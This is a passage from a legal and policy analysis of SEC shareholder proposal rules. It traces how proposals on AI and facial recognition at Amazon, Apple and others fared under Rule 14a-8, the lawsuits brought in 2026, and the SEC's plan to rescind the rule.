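### Stopping sales or reporting on them

Both proposals survived, although Harrington wanted information and the ICCR members wanted Amazon to stop selling. The sales ban in practice asked Amazon to leave the government market. It formally left the decision to the board, but to allow sales the board would have had to conclude that a surveillance technology did not contribute even to potential violations. It is hard to imagine an honest board concluding that while police forces were using the technology.

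SEC staff once went easier on proposals that asked for a report. In a 1983 release, the Commission told them to consider the report's subject, because otherwise a proponent could escape the ordinary business exclusion just by asking for a report. Companies have quoted that release in their exclusion requests ever since. The Rekognition decisions suggest that the principle can also help proponents, because a request to stop sales can survive if its subject is significant enough.

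This is only one pair of decisions, though, and a request to stop an activity is more likely to be challenged as micromanagement than a request for a report. In 2025 the staff let Mondelez exclude a proposal to adopt a policy against deforestation, but they did not allow the exclusion of several requests for reports. A proposal that a developer stop selling to armies would face the same risk of exclusion today, even if military use of AI were clearly significant to the company.

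The difference between asking a company to stop an activity and asking it to report on one did matter for duplication. Harrington's side argued that one proposal sought prohibition and the other disclosure, and the staff did not let Amazon exclude the proposal for a study as a duplicate. Two groups concerned about the same product can therefore reasonably hope to get both kinds of request onto one ballot.

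### Proposals that covered too much

On the day SEC staff ruled against Amazon over Rekognition, they allowed it to exclude a much milder proposal from the W. Andrew Mims Trust. The trust had asked for a board committee to review the "potential societal consequences" of Amazon's products and services and advise on strategy. Staff reasoned that the proposal "does not appear to focus on an issue that transcends ordinary ..." (SEC, 2019).

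The trust did address AI. Its supporting statement mentioned civil liberties and privacy, and its lawyer, Sanford Lewis, discussed bias in Rekognition at length in the reply to Amazon. But Lewis also told the staff that the proposal was not meant to take a position on any particular social issue, which made it difficult to show that the proposal focused on a significant one.

Two other Amazon decisions that spring fit the same explanation. Nelson reports that the staff let the company exclude a request they considered very general, for a yearly report on its effect on communities. They did not let it exclude a request for a report on hate speech and the sale of offensive products. Amazon had argued that choosing products was ordinary business, and that it had removed hundreds of thousands of listings in a year, including some that promoted hatred. The staff replied that the proposal focused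 on an issue significant to Amazon.

In 2019, a proposal that named a particular harm did better with SEC staff than one about harm in general, even though it asked more of Amazon. It sought a ban on government sales, which would have lost the company customers, while the other sought a committee to consider societal issues, which would have cost very little.

### AI reports at Apple, Disney and Paramount

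The AFL-CIO's funds then succeeded with a broad request. For Apple's 2024 meeting, they asked the company for a transparency report on its use of AI in its operations and for any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Their proposal at Disney, which four New York City pension funds co-filed, also asked about the board's role in overseeing AI. New York City funds sent Paramount the same request. Glass Lewis connects that year's AI proposals at media companies with the actors' and writers' strikes of 2023.

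Apple's lawyers made much of the proposal's breadth. They wrote that AI was integral to virtually every Apple product, from Siri to crash detection, and that the company might have to report on everything from its supply chain to the energy use of its buildings. They then fitted the proposal into categories that the staff had let companies exclude before:

- Business operations in general, such as a request that a pharmacy chain publish its yearly strategic plan.
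- The choice of technologies. Here they cited a proposal that an electricity company offer analogue meters and another that a railway develop a kit for converting its fleet to fuel cells.
- Ethical conduct in general, as in a 2022 proposal that PayPal's board compare its code of conduct with what the company actually did.
- Managing the workforce, because the supporting statement raised discrimination and job losses.

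They also argued that so much detail amounted to micromanagement. Disney made nearly the same argument and added, in Tonkovic (2024)'s summary, that using AI in artistic work raised complex intellectual property questions that shareholders couldn't assess. Paramount complained that the proposal had no limit based on risk or importance, so the required report would have to cover even routine office software.

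On 3 January 2024 the SEC staff refused Apple's request. Their only explanation was that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters and does not seek to micromanage the Company" (SEC, 2024). They sent the same sentence to Disney that day and to Paramount in April.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with the one about Amazon's societal risk committee. A report on every use of AI at Apple would also have been broad, and much of it would have covered uncontroversial uses. Perhaps the staff saw AI as a single issue, while "societal consequences" could mean anything. The change of test is at least as good an explanation, because Bulletin 14L was in force in 2024 and didn't require AI to be significant to each company.

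If the change of test explains the result, the three letters would help a proponent less under 14M. Apple could hardly deny that AI matters to it, because it told the staff that AI was in nearly all its products. But a company that uses AI to schedule deliveries could argue that AI matters little to its business, and that argument would be stronger than it was in 2024.

The staff also didn't specify in its letters which problem or problems made AI significant. According to Tonkovic, the AFL-CIO's supporting statement mentioned mass layoffs, deepfakes that could influence elections, and the use of copyrighted work and performers' likenesses without consent. Of these, only deepfakes come close to customer misuse, and the requested report was about Apple's own use of AI, so Rekognition is the closer case for a proposal about misuse.

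### Amazon's twelve requests in 2025

Amazon asked the staff to let it exclude twelve proposals in 2025. Glass Lewis reports that the staff agreed on five, proponents withdrew three, and the remaining four went to a vote. At least four of the five successes had nothing to do with AI or with customers' misuse of Amazon's technology. The staff answered these eight requests on 4 April:

| What the proposal asked for | Could Amazon exclude it? | Reason the staff gave |
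| --- | --- | --- |
| Report on meeting climate commitments as AI and data centres use more energy | No | It doesn't micromanage |
| Independent audit of warehouse working conditions | No | It transcends ordinary business |
| Report on discrimination against advertisers for political or religious views | No | Amazon hadn't explained whether the issue was significant to it |
| Report on reducing flexible plastic packaging | No | None, beyond rejecting the economic relevance ground |
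| Independent assessment of whether Amazon respects union rights | Yes | Ordinary business |
| Assessment of holding Bitcoin | Yes | Ordinary business |
| Report on conflicts between its climate commitments and its lobbying | Yes | Amazon had already substantially implemented it |
| Policy on directors' resignations | Yes | The proponent hadn't properly offered times to meet |

The only proposal among them that involved AI was about electricity. SEC (2025) staff said that the proposal did not micromanage Amazon, and Rinkerman (2025) notes in *AI Proxy Wars* that it appeared on the company's ballot. The staff's decision gives some indication of how much detail a proponent can ask for, but it does not address whether misuse is a matter of ordinary business.

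SEC staff reached opposite decisions on the union rights and warehouse proposals, although both asked for an independent check on how Amazon treats its workers. The union proposal had more than 20 backers, including large Nordic and British pension funds, and asked for an assessment of Amazon's "adherence to its stated commitment" to freedom of association and collective bargaining. The staff let Amazon exclude it. They did not let Amazon exclude the warehouse proposal, which came from Tulipshare, a much smaller investor.

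Neither letter explains the difference. Tulipshare had evidence specific to Amazon. Its supporting statement said that in 2023 the company employed 35% of US warehouse workers but accounted for 53% of the industry's serious injuries. Such evidence ought to count in a proposal's favor under a company-specific test. Amazon could cite a decision from the month before that had let Wells Fargo exclude a nearly identical union proposal. It also argued that its existing policies, and a report it had already published on the subject, made the issue less significant.

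The staff may have regarded injuries as a social problem and union relations as personnel management. Either way, the union decision is a warning for proponents who want to hold an AI developer to its own principles. A request to check whether the company keeps its promises on AI has the same form as the union proposal. It also resembles the PayPal proposal that the staff let the company exclude in 2022, while 14L was in force. The staff did not let Linde exclude a proposal of this form on climate lobbying, so such proposals aren't always excluded. But a human rights commitment does not by itself take a proposal outside ordinary business.

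Linde's shareholders had asked whether its lobbying matched its commitments, whereas Amazon's asked for its "framework" for identifying and addressing mismatches. SEC staff agreed that Amazon had already substantially implemented the request. A company can describe a framework without disclosing what it found when it applied it, so an AI developer could answer a request for its misuse framework by pointing to a policy it had already published.

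SEC staff did not allow Amazon to exclude a proposal about advertisers. Applying Staff Legal Bulletin 14M, the staff wrote that Amazon had not explained whether the issue was significant to the company, and so had not shown that the proposal concerned ordinary business. The ruling is of limited use to proponents, since another company might be able to exclude the same proposal by supplying that explanation.

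Some results depended on small details. The carpenters' pension fund offered Amazon two meeting dates, one nine days after filing, when the rule requires at least ten. Amazon told the fund about the mistake, the fund didn't correct it, and the SEC staff let the company exclude the proposal. Tulipshare's authorisation letter described a different proposal, about executive pay, but the staff accepted that its representative obviously had authority to act.

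Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Proxy Season Highlights* (2025) reports that SEC staff granted 199 company requests to exclude proposals that year and refused 87. Of the grants, 69 were for procedural failures. Another 87 proposals were excluded under the ordinary business exclusion, up from 58 in 2024. Amazon won five of the nine requests that the staff decided, a lower share than companies overall. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Tesla Get Limited Aid From SEC's Investor Activism Curbs* (2025) found that companies relying on the new guidance had succeeded at most slightly more than half the time.

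Alphabet and Meta gave the staff few chances to rule on AI. Glass Lewis counts one exclusion notice from Alphabet in 2025 and two from Meta. Open MIC's *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023) reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together challenged 28 proposals in 2022 and lost the overwhelming majority, then challenged only six in 2023. A company has little reason to pay lawyers for a challenge it expects to lose if its founders can defeat any proposal at the meeting.

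### Napalm, guns and military customers

Proponents did worse in the two weapons disputes that later reached the courts, because the staff sided with both Dow and Wal-Mart. Dow's shareholders wanted the company to stop making napalm. Wal-Mart's wanted only oversight and a report, but asking for less did not persuade the staff there either.

Both decisions are poor guides to what the staff would have done later. The Dow letter predates the exception for significant policy issues, and Judge Shwartz pointed out that the Wal-Mart proposal covered much more than guns. The staff later refused to let Amazon exclude the hate speech proposal, which shows that a retailer could lose an argument about product selection when the proposal named a narrower problem.

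Gibson Dunn's distinction under 14M between a company that makes guns and a shop that happens to sell them is harder to apply to AI. A developer that builds a targeting system for an army is like the gun maker. A cloud company will say it is more like the shop, because it rents out general computing and one military customer uses a small part of it. Amazon made a similar argument when it described Rekognition as one of 165 services, and the staff were not persuaded. But Amazon had built Rekognition itself and marketed it for identifying people. A cloud company's argument would be stronger if an army were using only storage and ordinary servers.

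The size of the contract does not necessarily decide the outcome, as SEC staff showed in their 2025 decision about a company with small operations in places like Russia and Ukraine. A proponent concerned about one army could cite that decision and the Rekognition decision. Neither involved a company that supplied AI for use in war, so she would have to argue by analogy on the most important point.

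### What a one-sentence letter is worth as precedent

SEC staff give short reasons for their rulings, but the published files usually include the company's full argument and often the proponent's reply. Readers can therefore see what the staff considered, though not which point convinced them.

The staff's reasoning is usually clearer when they refuse a company's request than when they grant it. When they refused Apple's request, they rejected everything it had argued under the ordinary business exclusion, including the points about breadth, technology, ethics and the workforce. When they agreed with Amazon about union rights, they accepted at least one of its arguments, but the letter doesn't identify which. The staff may also leave questions undecided. In the lobbying case, they said they did not need to address Amazon's separate objection to the proponents' paperwork.

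The letters were the most reliable guide to other rulings when a proponent used nearly the same words at another company under the same bulletin. Staff gave Apple, Disney and Paramount the same answer in 2024, and gave Amazon and Wells Fargo the same answer in 2025. The letters were much less reliable when lawyers compared proposals by topic. Apple likened AI to analogue meters and fuel cells because all are technologies, and it still lost. Gerber and Gim call the 2025 decisions "highly fact-specific", and Morrison Foerster describes many of them as "superficially conflicting".

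Earlier decisions never bound SEC staff, even on identical proposals. Mondaq's *The SEC Says It Will Not Review No-Action Requests* reports that the staff stressed this in November 2025, when they stopped answering most requests. In their view, a company may have reasonable grounds for excluding a proposal even if the staff once refused to let a company exclude the same or a similar one. They also said that the lack of an earlier letter in companies' favour doesn't prevent a company from excluding a new kind of proposal.

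If the AFL-CIO resubmitted its 2024 proposal word for word, Apple could therefore try again to exclude it. Apple would have to explain why a court should now accept arguments that the staff had rejected, and it could cite the move from 14L to 14M. A developer trying to exclude a proposal on customer misuse would have a weaker case, because Amazon's argument failed under a company-specific test. But the proponent would still have to explain to a judge why the staff were right, because the Rekognition letter would show only that they had disagreed with Amazon.

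## When companies exclude proposals without the SEC staff

On 17 November 2025 the SEC's staff announced that they would stop reviewing most exclusion requests for the season ending on 30 September 2026. They explained that a long government shutdown had left them with a backlog of company filings, and that companies and proponents already had an "extensive body of guidance" to work from (SEC, 2025).

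A company that still wanted a letter could get one by stating, without qualification, that it had a "reasonable basis" for leaving the proposal out. The staff would then reply, relying only on the company's word, that they would not object. These "no-objection" letters looked like the old no-action letters but contained no judgment on the merits. They didn't bind the Commission, although an enforcement case against a company that had one seemed very unlikely.

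The SEC staff issued no-objection letters quickly. The mining royalty company Royal Gold filed a notice on 12 January 2026 that it would exclude a proposal from As You Sow, a nonprofit that files proposals for itself and other shareholders. As You Sow told the SEC the next day that it would reply within three weeks. The staff issued the no-objection letter on 15 January, according to *Complaint Challenging Restrictions on Shareholder Proposal Rights* (Zinner, 2026).

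On 14 August 2026 the staff stopped issuing these letters. They also stopped reviewing claims that a proposal is an improper subject under state law, the one ground for exclusion they had still been reviewing. The shutdown was long over by then, and the staff said they wanted to concentrate on other filings, some of which the law requires them to review. The new policy has no end date. Companies must still file the 80-day notice, so a proponent learns of an exclusion while there is still time to act.

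### Amazon and the Baptists

The November policy determined the outcome of a proposal about AI misuse at Amazon. The American Baptist Home Mission Societies asked the board to report on "instances of misalignment" between Amazon's responsible AI policies and its sales of AI and cloud services. Bloomberg Government reported that the group was concerned about sales to Israel's military and to the US Department of Homeland Security, which includes the immigration enforcement agency ICE. The group argued that this work might not fit Amazon's stated commitments on matters like fairness, privacy and safety, and that the contracts could bring legal and business risks.

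The Baptists' request was fairly modest. They measured Amazon only against standards it had written and didn't ask it to drop either customer.

Amazon relied on the resubmission ground. Ronald Mueller, a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn, wrote to the SEC on 19 January 2026 that the proposal raised "the same substantive concerns" as the Baptists' earlier ones, the latest of which won 16.8% of the vote in 2024. The staff sent their no-objection letter on 30 January.

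Under the old process, the Baptists could have sent a reply, and the staff would have read it before deciding whether the proposals covered the same subject. In the 2019 dispute over facial recognition, Amazon had to persuade the staff and failed. In 2026 it only had to say that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal.

The staff also sent Amazon no-objection letters for proposals on employee pay and benefits and on the effects of US immigration policy. In all, Amazon sought to exclude seven proposals in 2026, and none reached a vote. In 2025, four of the twelve it challenged reached a vote.

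Other large developers made much less use of the new freedom to exclude proposals. Meta sought no exclusions in 2026, and Alphabet sought one. Founder control may explain why they held back, but Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder, also chose to include the request for a misuse report in its proxy statement again.

### The campaign against four directors

When a company excludes a proposal, shareholders can still vote against the directors responsible. On 20 April 2026, SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and three other groups wrote to Amazon's shareholders asking them to vote against four current or former members of the board's nominating and governance committee: Jonathan Rubinstein, Patricia Stonesifer, the lead independent director Jamie Gorelick, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The groups accuse the directors of excluding proposals unilaterally and failing to engage meaningfully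 with the proponents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026).

Voting against directors is a more serious threat at Amazon than it would be at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg can re-elect the whole board, but it is still a clumsy way to ask for a report. A pension fund that wants to know how armies use Amazon's AI may also want to keep Ng, an AI researcher, on the board. Amazon also couldn't tell from a vote against Ng which of the seven excluded proposals the fund cared about.

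Such a campaign also needs support from large funds, many of which consult proxy advisers. Before the season, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis said they would scrutinise exclusions. But they rarely recommended votes against directors over exclusions and generally deferred to companies that gave a substantive explanation, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Fully Withdraws from Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal No-Action Process* (2026).

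### Atkins's "proof of concept"

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins thinks the season went well. In a July 2026 speech to the Society for Corporate Governance, he called it a "proof of concept" and compared the staff's withdrawal to taking the training wheels off a bicycle. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, he said that companies did not exclude nearly everything, as some people had predicted, and that fear of lawsuits did not make them print proposals they could properly leave out, as others had predicted. One firm that tracks proposals found that companies omitted them at close to the 2025 rate. Shareholders sued over fewer than 4% of the proposals that companies said they would exclude. Several investor groups also reported more private agreements with companies than in earlier years.

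The private agreements between companies and proponents are Atkins's best evidence. When the staff won't rule, companies have more reason to negotiate, and so do proponents who can't afford to sue. Even ICCR's *Statement on the SEC's Decision to Discontinue Responding to No-Action Requests* (2026), which attacks the new policy, describes a negotiated withdrawal as the best outcome for both sides. But Atkins's figures don't show what companies promised in these agreements, or whether proponents would have got more if the staff could still have rejected a company's request to exclude a proposal.

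The steady omission rate is weaker evidence because it doesn't show that companies omitted the right proposals, and because the staff were already siding with companies most of the time in 2025. At Amazon, however, the results changed a lot.

The small number of lawsuits is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that most exclusions were sound or that most proponents couldn't afford a lawyer. Atkins said that one suit ended in the company's favour and three settled. He didn't mention that in another, a judge had ordered the company to print the proposal.

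Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, objected on the day the policy came out. She said it gave companies "a hall pass to do whatever they want", because the staff would not object even where they would have disagreed with the company's analysis. She also noted that the staff justified withdrawing by citing all the existing guidance, while reminding companies that the staff's earlier answers weren't binding, so a company could pick whichever guidance helped it. In January the Council of Institutional Investors' *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026) asked the agency to reverse the policy by the end of the season.

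ICCR argued in August that companies also lose certainty. A company used to know whether the staff agreed with an exclusion before it printed its proxy statement, and now the exclusion is tested only if somebody sues. ICCR said proponents might respond by opposing directors, publicising the exclusion, going to court, or presenting the proposal from the floor of the meeting. Presenting it from the floor gets the issue a hearing but few votes.

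Atkins said in his speech that companies don't need a staff letter to conclude that "what was once extraordinary" may now be ordinary business. An AI developer could therefore argue that AI misuse was a novel public issue in 2023 and is now a routine compliance problem, like card fraud at a bank. That would be a poor reading of the 1998 release, where the test is whether a policy issue is significant, not new, but the staff will no longer tell the developer so.

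### Six lawsuits

Shareholders filed six suits over exclusions in February and March 2026, all in federal district courts and none concerning AI. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) reports fewer than 30 such suits in the previous 50 years.

| Case | Court | What the proposal asked for | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *New York City Employees' Retirement System v. AT&T* | Southern District of New York | Disclosure of workforce diversity data | Settled in nine days; AT&T printed the proposal |
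| *Nathan Cummings Foundation v. Axon* | District of Columbia | Disclosure of political spending | Settled in three weeks; Axon agreed to disclose |
| *Masters v. PepsiCo* | Southern District of New York | Report on compliance with animal welfare policies in the supply chain | Settled in a day; PepsiCo agreed to print the proposal |
| *Comptroller of the State of New York v. BJ's Wholesale Club* | Massachusetts | Report on deforestation risks in the supply chain | Judge ordered BJ's to print the proposal |
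| *As You Sow v. Chubb* | District of Columbia | Report on recovering climate-related losses from those responsible | Judge refused an injunction; still pending in August 2026 |
| *Fonds des Missions v. UnitedHealth* | District of Columbia | Report on the health care consequences of ten years of acquisitions | Judge refused an injunction; proponent dropped the case |

Five of the companies had relied on the ordinary business exclusion. PepsiCo had cited a procedural defect, saying the shareholder's statement about when she could meet the company was inadequate. The law firm Fenwick points out that all six had given the SEC the "unqualified representation" needed for a no-objection letter, which evidently didn't prevent the lawsuits.

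The three companies that settled did so before a judge ruled on the exclusion. AT&T was in a weak position because its notice was short and cited only a 2021 staff letter about a different company. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had filed a detailed analysis but settled after the judge told the two sides to look for a solution. It will disclose its policies on political spending and certain contributions over five years, and the foundation will file no more proposals on the subject in that time. Axon's case is the only one of the six known to have led directly to disclosure, and it did so without a shareholder vote.

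Settling made sense for these companies. Solorzano, Rutenberg and Thomas (2026) note in *From No‑Action to Court Action* that a lawsuit is distracting and expensive and may delay the annual meeting, while most social and environmental proposals fail anyway. The lawyers, whose firm advises companies, think the staff's withdrawal may therefore have put more "low-value proposals" on ballots.

Someone who proposes an AI misuse report might therefore get the proposal into the company's proxy statement simply by suing. But the companies that settled were avoiding litigation over proposals they expected to defeat easily in a shareholder vote. A developer that fears what a misuse report would reveal has more reason to fight the lawsuit.

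### What a judge must decide

A proponent who sues shortly before a meeting needs a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is over. She must show that she will probably win, that without the order she would suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair, that refusing the order would hurt her more than granting it would hurt the company, and that the order would serve the public interest. The Chubb and UnitedHealth proponents both failed to show that they would probably win.

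This reverses an advantage proponents had with the SEC staff. Rule 14a-8 places the burden of persuasion on the company, so the company should have lost an evenly balanced dispute. In the Chubb case, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan required As You Sow to make a "clear showing" that it was entitled to an injunction. If the case is close at the injunction stage, the proposal stays off the ballot, even if the proponent might win a full trial a year later.

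As You Sow had asked Chubb, an insurer, for an outside report on whether using subrogation after climate-related losses would help the company and its customers. Subrogation lets an insurer that has paid for damage recover the money from whoever caused it. In *As You Sow v. Chubb Limited*, Judge Sooknanan accepted that climate change is a significant policy issue. But the 1998 release protects proposals that "focus on" such an issue, and the judge thought this one focused on subrogation, which Chubb's staff handle claim by claim as part of their daily work.

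The UnitedHealth proposal failed for a related reason. The court found the proposal so broad that it could cover "mundane aspects" of the company's operations, and held that it did not focus on health care policy, according to Mondaq's *Recent Shareholder Proposal Litigation Underscores the Need for Shareholder Proposal Reform*.

BJ's, a chain of warehouse stores, similarly argued in Massachusetts that a deforestation report was about managing its suppliers. But Judge Leo Sorokin granted the proponent an injunction in the *Order on Plaintiff's Motion for Injunctive Relief* (2026), finding that the proposal focused on deforestation and therefore transcended daily operations. BJ's printed the proposal, and the two sides agreed to end the case on 6 May, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *DiNapoli v. BJ's Wholesale Club Holdings, Inc* (2026).

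The three rulings are hard to reconcile, but the proposals differed in subject. The BJ's proponent asked about a harm and the risk it posed to the company, while As You Sow asked Chubb whether a particular business tool would help it deal with a harm. A request for a report on the risk that customers use a developer's models for cyberattacks looks more like the BJ's proposal. A request to assess whether faster account suspensions would reduce the company's losses from cyberattacks looks more like the Chubb proposal.

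These rulings are a thin basis for prediction. As Grannis, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *District Courts Weigh in on Shareholder Proposal Exclusions*, all three judges were forecasting who would win, and none gave a final decision on the merits. Sooknanan acknowledged that much remained unsettled, including how far a court should defer to the SEC's releases. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court limited deference to agencies' readings of their own rules, and neither side in the Chubb case had properly explained how that decision applied.

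The fate of an AI proposal could depend on whether a judge follows the Commission's releases. The text of Rule 14a-8(i)(7) mentions only "ordinary business operations", and the exception for significant policy issues comes from the releases. A judge who ignored them might let a developer exclude almost any question about its products. Companies could also lose the micromanagement objection, which comes from the releases too. Sooknanan said she didn't need to decide whether the rule contains a separate ban on micromanagement.

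A judge who follows the releases still has to choose between them. Sooknanan saw some tension between the 1976 release, under which the test is whether a proposal involves substantial policy considerations, and the 1998 release, under which the test is whether it focuses on them. The older wording would be more favorable to a misuse proposal that also deals with a developer's everyday controls. The judge also saw "some logic" in treating a request for a report more leniently than a request for action. But the Commission rejected that approach in the 1983 release, and As You Sow had itself urged the court to defer to the releases. Staff bulletins, including 14M, may carry even less weight because they express the staff's views, not the Commission's.

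None of the six cases tested the resubmission ground, which Amazon used against the Baptists. To win an injunction, the Baptists would have had to show that their new proposal probably did not address substantially the same subject as the old ones. The 1998 release's wording on significant policy issues wouldn't have helped them, because the resubmission ground applies however important the subject is.

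### What it costs to sue

The filing fee for a federal lawsuit is $405, but the main expense is the lawyers, who have to prepare an emergency motion, answer the company's arguments and appear at a hearing within a few weeks. A proponent who wins an injunction may also have to post a bond to cover the company's losses if the order later proves wrong. In the BJ's case, the plaintiff was New York State's pension fund, which could easily afford the $20,000 bond. That amount is ten times the smallest shareholding that qualifies someone to file a proposal.

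Most of the other plaintiffs also had institutional backing. New York City's pension funds sued AT&T, and the animal rights group PETA represented the individual shareholder who sued PepsiCo. A small religious order or a person with $2,000 of stock would probably need similar backing to sue. Zinner, who runs ICCR, says many shareholders will not be able to sue.

Proponents also have little time to get a ruling. The courts took 26 days to rule on the injunction against UnitedHealth, 28 days for Chubb and 51 for BJ's. Each of those periods fits within the 80 days between the exclusion notice and the final proxy statement, but only if the proponent sues promptly. As You Sow waited almost two months after Chubb refused to print its proposal. It then served its papers on an American subsidiary instead of the Swiss parent company, and had to serve them again under an international treaty. Sooknanan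 ruled on 31 March, two days before Chubb planned to finalise its proxy materials.

A proponent who is denied an injunction usually loses that year's vote but may be able to continue the case. Jones Day reports that As You Sow amended its complaint to say it would submit the identical proposal for Chubb's 2027 meeting, and asked the court to stop the company from excluding it again. That would give the judge time to answer the questions she had to leave open. The proponent of an AI proposal could do the same if its lawyers are willing to keep litigating into the next year and the Commission doesn't rescind Rule 14a-8, as it proposed in September 2026.

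### The suit against the SEC

A shareholder who sues a company can get one proposal into its proxy statement, but ICCR and As You Sow have sued the SEC to try to restore the review process for everyone. They filed in the federal district court in Washington on 19 March 2026, and the case went to Judge Carl Nichols (Pollard 2026, *Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility v. Securities and Exchange Commission*).

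They make three claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules:

- The November 2025 policy contradicts Rule 14a-8, because it relieves companies of their burden of persuasion and makes the proponent's right to reply meaningless.
- The policy is arbitrary, because neither the shutdown nor the existing guidance explains it. After earlier shutdowns the staff had simply gone back to work, and in October 2025 the SEC had said they would do so again.
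- The policy changes a rule in substance, so the Commission should have given the public notice and a chance to comment.

In August the staff cited a 1976 release in which the Commission said that it need not respond to companies' notices at all. The plaintiffs cite a passage from the same release in which the Commission said the staff "will always consider" information about alleged violations, including arguments that a company is wrong to omit a proposal. The two passages are compatible, since the staff could read a shareholder's reply without answering it. But under the November policy, the staff were issuing letters before that reply arrived.

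The parties finished briefing the case in June, and Nichols does not appear to have ruled. His ruling may now matter less than it would have in the spring, because the policy expired on 30 September and the August statement had already replaced it. Gunderson Dettmer expects that the reasoning of a ruling against the SEC would apply "with at least equal force" to the August statement. That seems doubtful for the first claim, because the plaintiffs' best argument was that the staff were approving exclusions without looking at them, and the staff have since stopped approving any. Not replying is easier for the SEC to defend than sending out letters on request, especially since it told the public 50 years ago that it didn't have to reply. The claim that the staff gave no good reason for abandoning a long-standing practice applies better to the August statement.

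The SEC could also argue that the case is moot, as the Supreme Court decided in the napalm case after Dow printed the proposal. The plaintiffs could answer that the staff have extended the challenged policy, not withdrawn it.

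## The plan to rescind Rule 14a-8 and leave proposals to state law

The shareholders who went to court in 2026 all relied on Rule 14a-8, which the SEC proposed to rescind on 16 September 2026. If the SEC adopts the plan in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), state law and companies' own governing documents would determine which proposals a company must put to a vote. No federal rule would then require an AI developer to include a shareholder's request for a misuse report in its proxy materials.

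The release would also amend Rule 14a-4, which covers the proxy card, the form on which shareholders tell the company how to vote their shares. Managers could vote the proxies they hold on proposals that are not on the card, unless a shareholder ticks a box to stop them. *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* (Atkins, 2026) describes the two changes as independent, so the Commission could adopt either one alone.

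### The dispute over section 14(a)

Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids anyone to solicit proxies in breach of the SEC's rules. It lets the SEC make whatever rules are "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The original section did not mention shareholder proposals, but the Commission has treated it as authority for Rule 14a-8 since 1942. It now says the rule goes too far. Atkins's version of the argument has four steps:

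1. The SEC has only the powers that Congress gave it.
2. Congress has not given it the power to decide which matters are a proper subject for a shareholder vote.
3. That is a question of corporate governance, which belongs to the state where a company is incorporated.
4. Rule 14a-8 makes the SEC decide it anyway.

Investor groups say Congress has given the SEC the authority for Rule 14a-8. In July 2026 several of them asked the SEC to amend the rule instead of rescinding it, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* cites section 14(a) and the Commission's broad power over proxy statements. On this view, the rule governs what a proxy statement must contain. A company that asks shareholders for their votes has to tell them what they could be voting on, which is how the SEC justified the rule in 1942. The rule doesn't make a proposal valid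 under state law or require a board to carry it out.

The proponents can also use *Business Roundtable*, the 1990 decision that SpaceX might cite against them. The court struck down a rule about how many votes a share carries, but it said federal proxy regulation aims to let absent shareholders control a company about as well as they could by attending the meeting. A shareholder at the meeting can make a proposal, and Rule 14a-8 gives absent shareholders a chance to vote on it.

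The SEC's best answer is that Rule 14a-8 does more than inform shareholders. A company could tell them in one sentence that somebody plans to raise AI misuse at the meeting. The rule also makes the company print up to 500 words from the proponent, add the proposal to the proxy card and pay for the mailing. Supporters of rescission can also cite Congress's 2010 amendment to section 14(a), which expressly says that the SEC may require companies to include shareholders' nominees for director. They can argue that the amendment was hardly needed if the section already allowed the SEC to give shareholders space in the company's proxy statement. Opponents can reply that Congress did not change the rule, then 68 years old, when it amended the section on which the rule depended.

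Atkins's argument is stronger on the exclusions. No state statute addresses whether AI misuse is a significant enough policy issue to escape the ordinary business exclusion. Ising and colleagues write that doubts about the rule's legal basis are greatest where it has produced a body of federal "common law" on proper subjects. But most of that law exists to let companies leave proposals out. If the SEC has no authority to judge subjects, it could delete those exclusions and require companies to print anything that state law allows, which would favor proponents. The argument about proper subjects therefore doesn't justify rescission unless the SEC also lacks the authority to require companies to print proposals at all.

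Atkins rejects any narrower change because, he says, refining the rule "would continue to ensnare the Commission" in matters for the states. That argument was more convincing when the staff ruled on hundreds of requests a year. The staff no longer do so, and judges routinely interpret state law.

A court reviewing the rescission would interpret section 14(a) independently. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, though they may give weight to one the agency adopted early and has held consistently. The Commission's long-held reading is that section 14(a) authorizes the rule, which helps the investor groups. The outcome is still hard to predict, because the current Supreme Court has been sceptical of agencies that claim broad powers from general statutory language. If the courts agreed with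 the Commission that section 14(a) does not authorize the rule, a later Commission could not restore it without new legislation.

### The policy reasons

The SEC also gives separate policy reasons, which might save the rescission if a court rejected the argument about authority. It says that many of the original justifications for the rule have not held up in practice or are less compelling today. It also says the rule has had three unintended consequences: shareholders use it to influence their dealings with companies in ways it was not designed for, the SEC has to make judgments about state law, and states and companies have had little reason to develop their own rules.

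The Commission's complaint about influence is odd, because in July Atkins counted private agreements between companies and proponents as a success of the 2026 season. A company signs such an agreement partly because the proponent could otherwise put the matter to a vote. Without the rule, a small shareholder who wants to discuss misuse has much less leverage to get a promise from the company.

Atkins also questioned, in remarks quoted by ESG Dive, whether shareholders should be able to make companies solicit votes for their proposals "at little or no expense to the shareholder". That is a fair question about a person with $2,000 of stock, but the SEC could address it by raising the ownership threshold or charging a fee, without abolishing the rule.

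In *U.S. Chamber Welcomes SEC's Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal Rulemaking* (2026), Mike Flood, a senior vice president at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, said that "special interests have exploited Rule 14a-8" at the expense of companies and their shareholders, and praised the SEC for seeking a long-term solution. In its formal comment of 20 November, *Letter on Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation* (2026), the Chamber says it speaks for businesses of every size that are subject to the proxy rules. It therefore represents the companies that receive proposals, and many of the investors who vote on those proposals disagree with it.

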